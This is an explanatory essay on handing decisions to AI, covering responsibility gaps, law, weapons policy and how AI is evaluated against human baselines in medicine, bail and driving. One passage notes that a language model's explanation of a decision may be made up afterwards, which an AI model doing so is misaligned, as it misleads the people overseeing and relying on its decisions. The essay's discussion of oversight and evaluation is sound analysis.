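Few people think today's machines are responsible either, which leaves nobody responsible. In Berber's example, a banker who refuses a loan can say that she trusted a system that decides better than she does. The engineers can say they did their best to make it more reliable than people, and the legislators can say it does less harm than the alternative. With so many people contributing, each can feel that the result was someone else's doing.

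The premise about control looks too strong. People often hold employers responsible for things their staff do that the employers could not control. In a thesis on unforeseen harms, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate, even if they later neither controlled the system nor knew what it was doing. This reply is most convincing when those people knew the risk. A hospital that adopts a tool knowing that it misses two dangerous drug interactions in every hundred has accepted those misses, even though it cannot predict which patients they will affect. It is harder to blame anyone for a fault that no reasonable test would have found, though the law can still require someone to compensate the patient even if nobody is to blame.

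Organisations can also fill the gap by blaming a person who barely controlled the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 Council of Europe study quoted by Susienka, Karen Yeung warns that supervisors may become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". For example, a doctor who has an hour to sign 200 preselected renewals can spend only 18 seconds on each, but could be blamed for signing one that injures a patient.

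AI may prevent people from assigning responsibility to anyone, or may lead them to assign it unfairly, and *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) treats both dangers as part of one problem. Adding a reviewer reduces the first danger but can increase the second. Berber points out that reviewers may accept recommendations they disagree with, because they would get more blame for a mistake if they had gone against the system's advice. A fair arrangement would give reviewers the time, information and authority to overrule the system, and would hold managers responsible for the pace they set.

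### The case for delegating anyway

Berber asks whether these losses might be worth accepting. If AI systems make fewer morally wrong decisions than people do, society could reduce harm by following them, or people could go on acting as moral agents and do more harm. Berber compares this to the free-will defence in theology, which holds that God permits evil because preventing it would deprive people of free will. Anyone who insists on human decisions must similarly believe that exercising human judgement is worth the harm it causes.

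She doesn't choose a side, but she notes that people have given up moral agency before, by letting courts settle their disputes instead of taking revenge. They did so because people are poor judges in their own cause, and most people regard the change as an achievement of civilisation. She suggests deciding field by field, because the loss of agency might be justified if it saves hundreds of lives in one field, but might not be if it raises profits in another.

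The theological comparison probably understates the case for delegation, because in a hospital or a court the benefits and the harms usually go to different people. A doctor who makes the decision keeps the role of moral agent, but the patient suffers any mistake. Suppose that doctors make a harmful error in five of every 1,000 renewals and software in three. If a health service handled a million renewals a year and insisted on doctors, it would injure 2,000 more patients each year. Respect for those patients' dignity would be a poor justification. A wrongly imprisoned defendant is likewise not consoled to learn that a human being made the mistake and felt the weight of it, and the imprisonment is itself an affront to the defendant's dignity.

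Kerr and Millar's *Delegation, Relinquishment, and Responsibility* concludes that people should sometimes hand authority to "expert robots" that consistently outperform them, especially when time is short. This argument is very strong when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, but much weaker for sentencing, where people dispute the aims. Cox likewise argues that uncertainty about values undermines the claim that machines would make better decisions.

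An obvious compromise is for AI to advise and a person to decide. Berber finds this attractive in theory but sees practical problems. The person would need an explanation good enough to judge the recommendation by, which developers may be unable to provide, and in an emergency people may die while the decision is delayed. She also asks when it is rational for a reviewer to disagree with a system that makes far fewer mistakes. A reviewer who cannot tell which recommendations are wrong would do best to accept them all, which makes the review pointless.

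A single handover poses a less stark choice than Berber's dilemma. Doctors who stop approving routine renewals still make many moral decisions, including which patients the software may handle. The case for keeping a decision with people seems strongest when people disagree about its aims and the person deciding owes a duty to someone whose life will change. Sentencing meets both conditions, while most renewals meet neither. A patient who is about to lose a treatment should probably hear that from a doctor who has thought about the case, even if software did the calculations.

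Letting people choose between a human and an AI would avoid some of the conflict. A patient who wants a doctor to renew her prescription can accept a longer wait, and one who prefers the software can use it. A defendant's choice between a human judge and an AI also affects victims and the public, so the defendant's preference alone cannot settle it.

### People who would rather not decide

People who face a hard moral choice may be glad to hand it over, and for poor reasons. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this in two online experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Earlier studies had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, but those studies often used imaginary cases.

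In the first experiment, 800 participants, mostly students, faced a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. They could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten, and nobody's pay depended on the choice. Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome.

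Seventeen per cent of participants delegated the choice when the delegate was an AI, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. It made no significant difference whether participants were choosing which donation to make or which donation voucher to destroy.

The second experiment used 894 people in Germany and 3,949 in the United States. Again, more people delegated to the AI (27.8%) than to a person (18.3%). This time the researchers told some participants that the decision was hypothetical:

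| Delegate | Decision was hypothetical | Decision was real |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% delegated | 29.7% delegated |
| Another participant | 20.7% delegated | 15.9% delegated |

People were more willing to delegate to the AI when the decision was real than when it was hypothetical, and less willing to delegate to a person. Delegation to AI differed by only about four percentage points. Hüholt and Szech write that it was "40% less likely" in hypothetical decisions, but this overstates the change because their figure compares the shift in the AI group with the opposite shift in the human group.

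Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that an AI is competent so that they can pass responsibility to it with a clear conscience. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave a rating of 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so participants' earlier opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the difference.

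People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by a further 0.24 if they delegated to an AI. But it is unclear whether delegating reduced their sense of responsibility or whether people who felt less responsible were more likely to delegate. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and only 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech regard the first explanation as a rationalisation, but it may have been sincere, since participants who did not delegate had to make an unfamiliar choice within 20 seconds.

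The effects are modest, most participants decided for themselves, and choosing between two good charities is very different from sentencing someone. The most important result for institutions is that people delegated more often when they found the choice harder. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found it very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. If judges or doctors behave the same way, they will tend to delegate the cases that Susienka most wants them to keep. An institution should therefore decide in advance which cases its staff may delegate, rather than leave that decision to whoever is facing a hard case.

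### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In those cases, people have the right to have a person review the decision if they ask, but not to have a person make it.

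The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR made the rule easy to avoid, since companies could add a nominal human reviewer. The SCHUFA ruling made this harder, because a credit score can itself now count as an automated decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

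These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). Until December 2027, hiring software doesn't have to meet Article 14, though a job applicant it turns down can already invoke Article 22.

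Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Pope Leo XIV has proposed a broader boundary. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His list resembles Susienka's, but he demands less than she does, since "oversight" could mean anything from a doctor's decision on each case to an occasional audit. The Pope added that many of the ethical principles are already known and that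 the world now needs institutions to apply them.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

International talks on weapons show that states can agree on a principle without agreeing on a rule. In 2019 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further, because even states and experts who want meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. The principle alone rules out very little, since a commander could accept responsibility for launching a weapon that then selects its own targets.

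In the United States, the supplier Anthropic tried to set limits by contract, seeking assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

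Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and an army has reason to worry about a supplier that can change how its tools behave. Park's work on built-in priorities suggests that this worry is realistic. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and if the law sets no limit, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left. A limit in a contract is still weak, because the government can look for another supplier with fewer conditions. Legislation would bind every supplier and the military. These court rulings concerned security and free speech, so they don't settle whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill.

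### Keeping someone answerable

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may pursue aims of their own. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, which governs what Congress may delegate to expert agencies and how courts review those agencies. The paper is about using AI to help regulate AI, but most of these rules would also suit a hospital or a benefits office.

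Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when delegating power to it, and Congress must delegate explicitly on questions of major significance. By analogy, a clinic should state what its renewal software is for and which patients it may handle, and should not let the software expand its own role. Caputo suggests that some matters might not be delegable to AI at all, or only under close human instruction and oversight. His examples are setting the level of risk at which an AI system counts as critically dangerous and the military use of autonomous AI.

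Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision is right, but they can check how it was made. They ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, and they reject justifications that it thought of afterwards. Agencies also have to announce proposed rules and consider public comments, which adds legitimacy and brings in local knowledge. For instance, patients could tell a clinic that many of them buy painkillers that never appear in their records.

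The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to transfer, because a language model's explanation may be made up after the decision, and courts reject such explanations. Caputo hopes that inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning will eventually reveal more about why it reached a decision than anyone can learn about an official's motives. That would be a great advance, but a hospital buying a system now cannot count on it.

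Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the analogy with agencies has limits. A committee can question the people in an agency, and a minister or president can often dismiss them, but dismissing software punishes nobody. The official who approved the handover therefore has to take the agency head's place, explaining the system's decisions to those affected and being dismissed if the handover was reckless.

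## Comparing the AI with the people it would replace

An official accountable for a handover needs to know how the software compares with the staff who do the job now. That requires a human baseline, a measure of how well those staff do on the same cases and outcomes as the AI. Software that gets three renewals in every 1,000 wrong is better than doctors who get five wrong, but worse than doctors who get one wrong.

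Many organisations have never measured how often their own staff make the wrong decision. A clinic knows how many prescriptions its doctors renewed last year, but probably not how many they should have refused. It could find out by having its doctors and the software separately decide the same sample of past requests. A panel of physicians and pharmacists would then judge the decisions against the full records, without knowing which came from the software. If the clinic instead scores the software by how often it agrees with the doctors, it treats the doctors' decisions as correct by definition and marks the software wrong whenever it avoids one of their mistakes.

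The doctors in such a test should have their usual time and information. Doctors who know they are being tested may spend ten minutes on a request that normally gets one, and the software would then be compared with a service that patients don't actually receive. But if the clinic could afford another doctor, the fair comparison is with the less hurried service it could then offer.

### Formulas against clinicians

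Psychologists have made such comparisons for more than 70 years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training, return to crime or recover from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

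*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared people's predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. A meta-analysis of mental health predictions by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that formulas were about 13% more accurate.

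In this research, formulas roughly tied with experts about as often as they beat them, so the common summary "formulas beat experts" is too strong. A tie still favours the formula if it is cheaper. Meehl also separated collecting information from combining it. Formulas were better at combining it, but they often relied on facts that a person had noticed and written down.

Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. That fact should override the formula. But experts see such exceptions too often. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the evidence included an interview, even though an interview is where one would expect to learn of exceptions.

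Some of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same risks independently. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so one might ask for $9,500 and another for $16,700. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of judgements into two parts:

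mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average. A group of experts who are right on average but typically stray by 3 units has a mean squared error of 0² + 3² = 9. A formula that is always 2 units too high has a mean squared error of 2² + 0² = 4, so it does better even though it is never right.

In *Man versus model of man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to psychologists' past diagnoses of patients. Most of the formulas diagnosed more accurately than the psychologists they imitated, apparently because they applied each psychologist's own reasoning without lapses.

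A language model doesn't automatically have this advantage. Its answers also vary, so testers should give it each case several times and measure its noise as well as its bias.

### When the two sides make different mistakes

The comparison is easy if one side makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Often one side misses more and the other raises more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patients come for a test and 100 of them have the disease:

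| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| All patients judged correctly | 89% | 81% |
| Sick patients found | 80% | 90% |
| Alarms that are correct | 47% | 33% |

People are more accurate overall, but the AI finds more of the sick patients. Switching to the AI prevents 10 misses and adds 90 false alarms, so it is an improvement only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

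How many extra false alarms to accept for each miss avoided is a value judgement, and more data won't settle it. If a miss means an untreated cancer and a false alarm means a second scan, most people would probably accept the AI. If the AI is looking for benefit fraud and a false alarm stops a family's income for two months, many would not. The organisation should choose the ratio before it sees the results, since afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that favours the system it already wants.

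The break-even ratio also depends on how common the disease is:

break-even ratio = (extra false-alarm rate ÷ extra detection rate) × (1 − π) ÷ π

Here π is the share of patients who have the disease. The AI's false-alarm and detection rates are both 10 percentage points higher than the doctors' (20% instead of 10%, and 90% instead of 80%). With π at 10%, the ratio is 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If the hospital uses the same software on a population where only 1% are sick, the ratio rises to 99. A system worth using in a specialist clinic can therefore do more harm than good in general screening, even if its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

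Sometimes the hospital can avoid the value judgement. Most diagnostic software produces a score, and the hospital chooses the score at which the software sounds an alarm. It can raise that threshold until the AI gives 90 false alarms, the same number as the doctors. If the AI then misses fewer patients than the doctors' 20, it is better however serious a miss is.

### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

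*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The study used records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released later failed to appear. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, and tested it on cases not used in training.

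The test lacks outcome data for cases where the earlier human decision prevented anyone from seeing the outcome, which is known as the problem of selective labels. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows which jailed defendants would have missed one if released. They may differ from released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have acted on something that never reached the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

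The researchers first looked only at released defendants, whose outcomes they could see. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. These judges were also jailing people whom the algorithm rated as much safer, so a lenient standard alone does not explain the releases.

The next step used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. An example with invented numbers shows the method:

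1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict one releases 80, of whom 14 miss court.
2. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and let the algorithm choose the ten it would jail.
3. If seven of those ten did miss court, 11 of the remaining 80 did.
4. The algorithm and the strict judge have now both released 80 people, with 11 missed court dates for the algorithm and 14 for the judge.

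This method works because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge released, so every outcome needed for the comparison is on record. In the real data, the algorithm was better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail.

But the method cannot test what happens when an algorithm releases people whom judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would behave like released ones with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Each figure holds one kind of mistake constant, so the algorithm does better than the judges however one weighs missed court dates against time in jail. The gains shrank but did not disappear when they assumed that the jailed defendants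 were more dangerous than the released ones.

This is a stronger test than most predictive tools get, and it answers part of the complaint that such tools merely copy judges' flaws. But it was still a simulation in which no judge used the algorithm, and a judge who did might have overruled it, wisely or not. Some judges may also have been trying to prevent violence or keep a parent at home, whatever the statute said, and judging them by missed court dates would penalize them for pursuing a different aim. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed part of this by showing that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities as well as missed court dates.

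Selective labels affect many other decisions. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a clinic doesn't learn whether a patient would have been fine on a drug that a doctor stopped. An evaluation that leaves these cases out tests the AI only on cases where people took the risk.

### Diagnosis in simulated patients

Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by choosing cases whose answer is already known. Microsoft did this with MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, in a study that Science published on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

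| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation works. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to the right question or test. A second model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be nearly the same as under the published diagnosis.

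MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the likeliest diseases, one picks tests that would tell them apart, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others' work. Cost matters in the comparison because a system could find more diseases simply by testing for everything. Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, ordered tests and visits worth $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. With the panel of five, the same model was slightly more accurate, and its tests and visits cost $2,397 per case.

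The simulation seems careful. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and decided that none revealed the diagnosis. Other physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, usually because they found it too strict. The researchers also kept the 56 newest cases for a final test, partly because the older ones might have been in a model's training data.

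The physicians' score is the less reliable part of the comparison. The 2025 version reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors, 80% against 20%. In the Science paper, physicians' scores rose from 22% to 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, which left the AI about 2.3 times as accurate. The AI had hardly changed between the two versions. A hospital that read only the ratio in 2025 would have concluded that its doctors were much further behind the AI than they are when they can look things up.

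A generalist who is baffled by a patient normally calls a specialist, so even 36% isn't the baseline for a hospital. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with specialist teams. The result for typical emergency cases is therefore more relevant to most patients, and the AI still has a large lead there, of 33 percentage points.

Simulated cases also leave out much of medicine. Journals publish cases because the patient had something worth diagnosing, so these 304 can't show how often the system would find a disease in someone who just needs rest. The study therefore omits most of the false-alarm row of the table above. The simulated patient is a text file, so the system doesn't have to deal with forgotten symptoms or a confused history. When someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a result consistent with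 the rest of the case, whereas real tests sometimes mislead. Nobody receives any treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would live longer.

A study using records of real emergency patients found a narrower gap. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model dates from 2024, so a current one would probably do better. But the emergency part of the study covered only 76 patients, so the difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about nine patients.

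Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The trial will measure how well the system sorts patients in the emergency waiting room, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It should include some of the healthy, confused and mildly ill people missing from the journal cases.

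### Driverless cars in real traffic

Road safety allows a more direct comparison, because driverless cars already drive among the public and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, covers the taxis' first 56.7 million miles. It sorts crashes into 11 types and uses state mileage figures and police crash reports for the human baseline. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists the main findings relative to that baseline: 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

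That study passed peer review but came from Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own study. It found 68% fewer crashes overall, TechSpot reports, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog (2026). Waymo's count was similar, with 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles to March 2026, EVwire reports. Waymo also counted 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That was 45 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 48.

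The results vary by city. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the company was still testing there and had driven few miles.

The "human drivers" in the baseline include drunk drivers, teenagers and people looking at their phones. The comparison is fair, or even understates the gain, if a Waymo replaces a trip by one of them, but the gain is probably smaller if it replaces a sober taxi driver in a new car. The benchmark is also specific to Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, as TechSpot points out, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a competitor that keeps its mileage secret.

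Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) worked out the distance required in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than people, one needs a distance at which a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such luck:

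m = ln(20) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost the required distance. But the formula assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars (in one, a speeding driver hit a Waymo that had stopped at a light). A fleet with some deaths has to drive further before we can statistically distinguish its death rate from that of human drivers. The evidence on injuries is already strong enough to favour the driverless cars where Waymo runs them, and the drop in serious injuries makes a higher death rate unlikely.

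A clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of five harmful errors per 1,000 renewals from a rate of three, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to check about 15,600 renewals by its doctors and as many by the software. A pilot with 500 patients could find no errors and still provide almost no information about rare, serious ones, so small clinics would have to pool their results.

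### What one accuracy figure hides

An average can improve while some people are worse off. In the example with 1,000 patients, the doctors found 80 of the 100 sick and the AI found 90. Suppose 75 of the sick belong to a majority group and 25 to a minority:

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority patients found | 60 of 75 (80%) | 72 of 75 (96%) |
| Minority patients found | 20 of 25 (80%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |

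The AI finds more sick patients overall, but the doctors are more likely to find a sick patient from the minority group. The hospital would learn this only if it counted each group's results separately.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose a set of tests to catch such problems before a hospital starts using a tool. The name stands for five questions:

- Reliability: does the output stay the same if a clinic records the same facts differently, for example with a lab result in other units?
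- Inclusivity: does the tool work equally well for different groups of patients?
- Sensitivity: how many patients get a different answer if the hospital moves the alarm threshold?
- Equity: do the predictions follow patients' actual medical need?
- Deployability: is the tool fast enough, and are its explanations consistent?

The tests return a pass, a fail or "inconclusive", depending on the statistical uncertainty. The "inconclusive" result is useful because a small sample can't show that a tool treats every group well, and a plain pass mark would hide that. Equity is a diagnostic check, so a tool can't pass or fail it.

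A model tested on 99,492 records of diabetic patients from American hospitals easily passed the reliability test. But its AUC differed by 0.262 between groups of patients, more than half the distance from guessing (0.5) to perfection (1). Moving the threshold changed the model's answer for up to 49.1% of patients. Hospitals routinely adjust thresholds, often to reduce alarms, and may not realise how many patients they are reclassifying.

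These figures need some caution because the share of patients who get a different answer depends on how far the threshold is moved, and a hospital could reasonably dispute the default pass marks. Bellibatlu and colleagues also used public datasets, one from 1989, instead of products that hospitals have bought. But they found similar failures with several types of model and in credit and income data, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one algorithm or to medicine.

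RISED also has no human baseline. A gap of 0.262 between groups may not disqualify an AI, because doctors may have a gap too, and nobody will know its size until someone gives them the same cases. Most of the tests would work on people. For example, researchers could show a doctor the same patient's facts twice in different formats, or compare how well the doctor diagnoses men and women.

A good result may also not hold when conditions change. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well where it was developed. On 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, its AUC was 0.60, and refitting it to local data raised that to 0.75. Small changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. A 2024 American health survey had rotated out its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol. Moving the threshold then changed the prediction for up to 64.2%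 of people, the largest share for any dataset in the study. The bail algorithm would have a similar problem today, because New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies in 2020.

A tool can even be accurate at predicting the wrong thing, as was the one that chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that it would have passed the usual statistical checks, because its cost predictions were about right within each racial group. Only a comparison with a separate measure of illness could show that it passed over Black patients who were as sick as patients it chose.

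### Predicting well and improving outcomes

All these measures concern the quality of the judgement, but patients and defendants care about what happens to them afterwards. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should evaluate a predictive tool as a change of policy, by comparing outcomes with and without it.

Their examples from education show why. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme in which advisers used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts which schoolchildren will drop out, found weak effects or none. The studies differ in design and in the age of the students, so comparing them can't establish why the results differed. But the Georgia State trial tested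 predictions together with advice for the student, while a warning alone leaves the school to work out what to do.

Ranking people by risk can also send help to those who would benefit less from it. Suppose one student has a 90% chance of dropping out with or without a tutor, while a tutor would cut another student's chance from 50% to 20%. If the school accurately predicts each student's risk and tutors those at highest risk first, it will start with the first student, whom tutoring doesn't help. To help the most students, the school needs to predict the effect of tutoring on each one, which requires data on what happened to similar students with and without it.

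Sepsis alerts have had similarly mixed results. In an outside evaluation, the widely used Epic model discussed earlier missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. (Epic has since revised it.) Staff who get so many alerts may start to ignore them, including the correct ones. Liu and colleagues also cite a different sepsis system that appeared to reduce deaths, but the evidence comes from comparing the hospital before and after the system was introduced, and other things may have changed in the meantime. They see the same difficulty in New Jersey, which began using algorithmic risk assessments for bail in 2017. Pretrial detention fell sharply, but reformers were pressing for fewer detentions anyway.

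Without a predictive model, an organisation would often follow a manual rule rather than rely on a person's free judgement. Liu and colleagues call what the organisation would do without the model the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they borrow from Johnson and Zhang (2022). Housing agencies, for instance, give priority to broad categories of applicants that combine medical need, ties to the area and old ideas about who deserves help. A model that predicts which applicants will become homeless might beat the rule on that one outcome and still ignore two things that the local council meant the rule to do. The council would have to decide whether it still wants those things before anyone could say which system is better.

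An accurate tool changes nothing if the staff don't use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given software that recommended the best programme for each jobseeker, and they largely ignored it.

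## Testing people and AI working together

The caseworkers who ignored their software got nothing from it, however good its recommendations were, but people who do consult an accurate AI can also gain very little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and randomly chose some of them to use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

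A hospital therefore can't predict how well its doctors will do with an AI from the AI's accuracy alone. It also needs to know how often the doctors accept the AI's wrong advice and reject its right advice. Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with unaided physicians, for example, didn't measure how well physicians diagnose when they use MAI-DxO.

### Too much trust and too little

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms of automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

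Sánchez reports an experiment on each. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the other experiment, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, perhaps because the absence of a prompt reassured them.

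These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a working system should make, and no patient depended on the readings. But training may not be enough to prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped at all. The problem isn't specific to AI either, since doctors in a further experiment did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert.

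The opposite mistake is to reject good advice. Researchers call this underreliance, or algorithm aversion when it comes from a dislike of machines. Correcting one mistake can worsen the other. For example, a hospital that keeps warning its doctors about AI errors may also make them more suspicious of correct advice.

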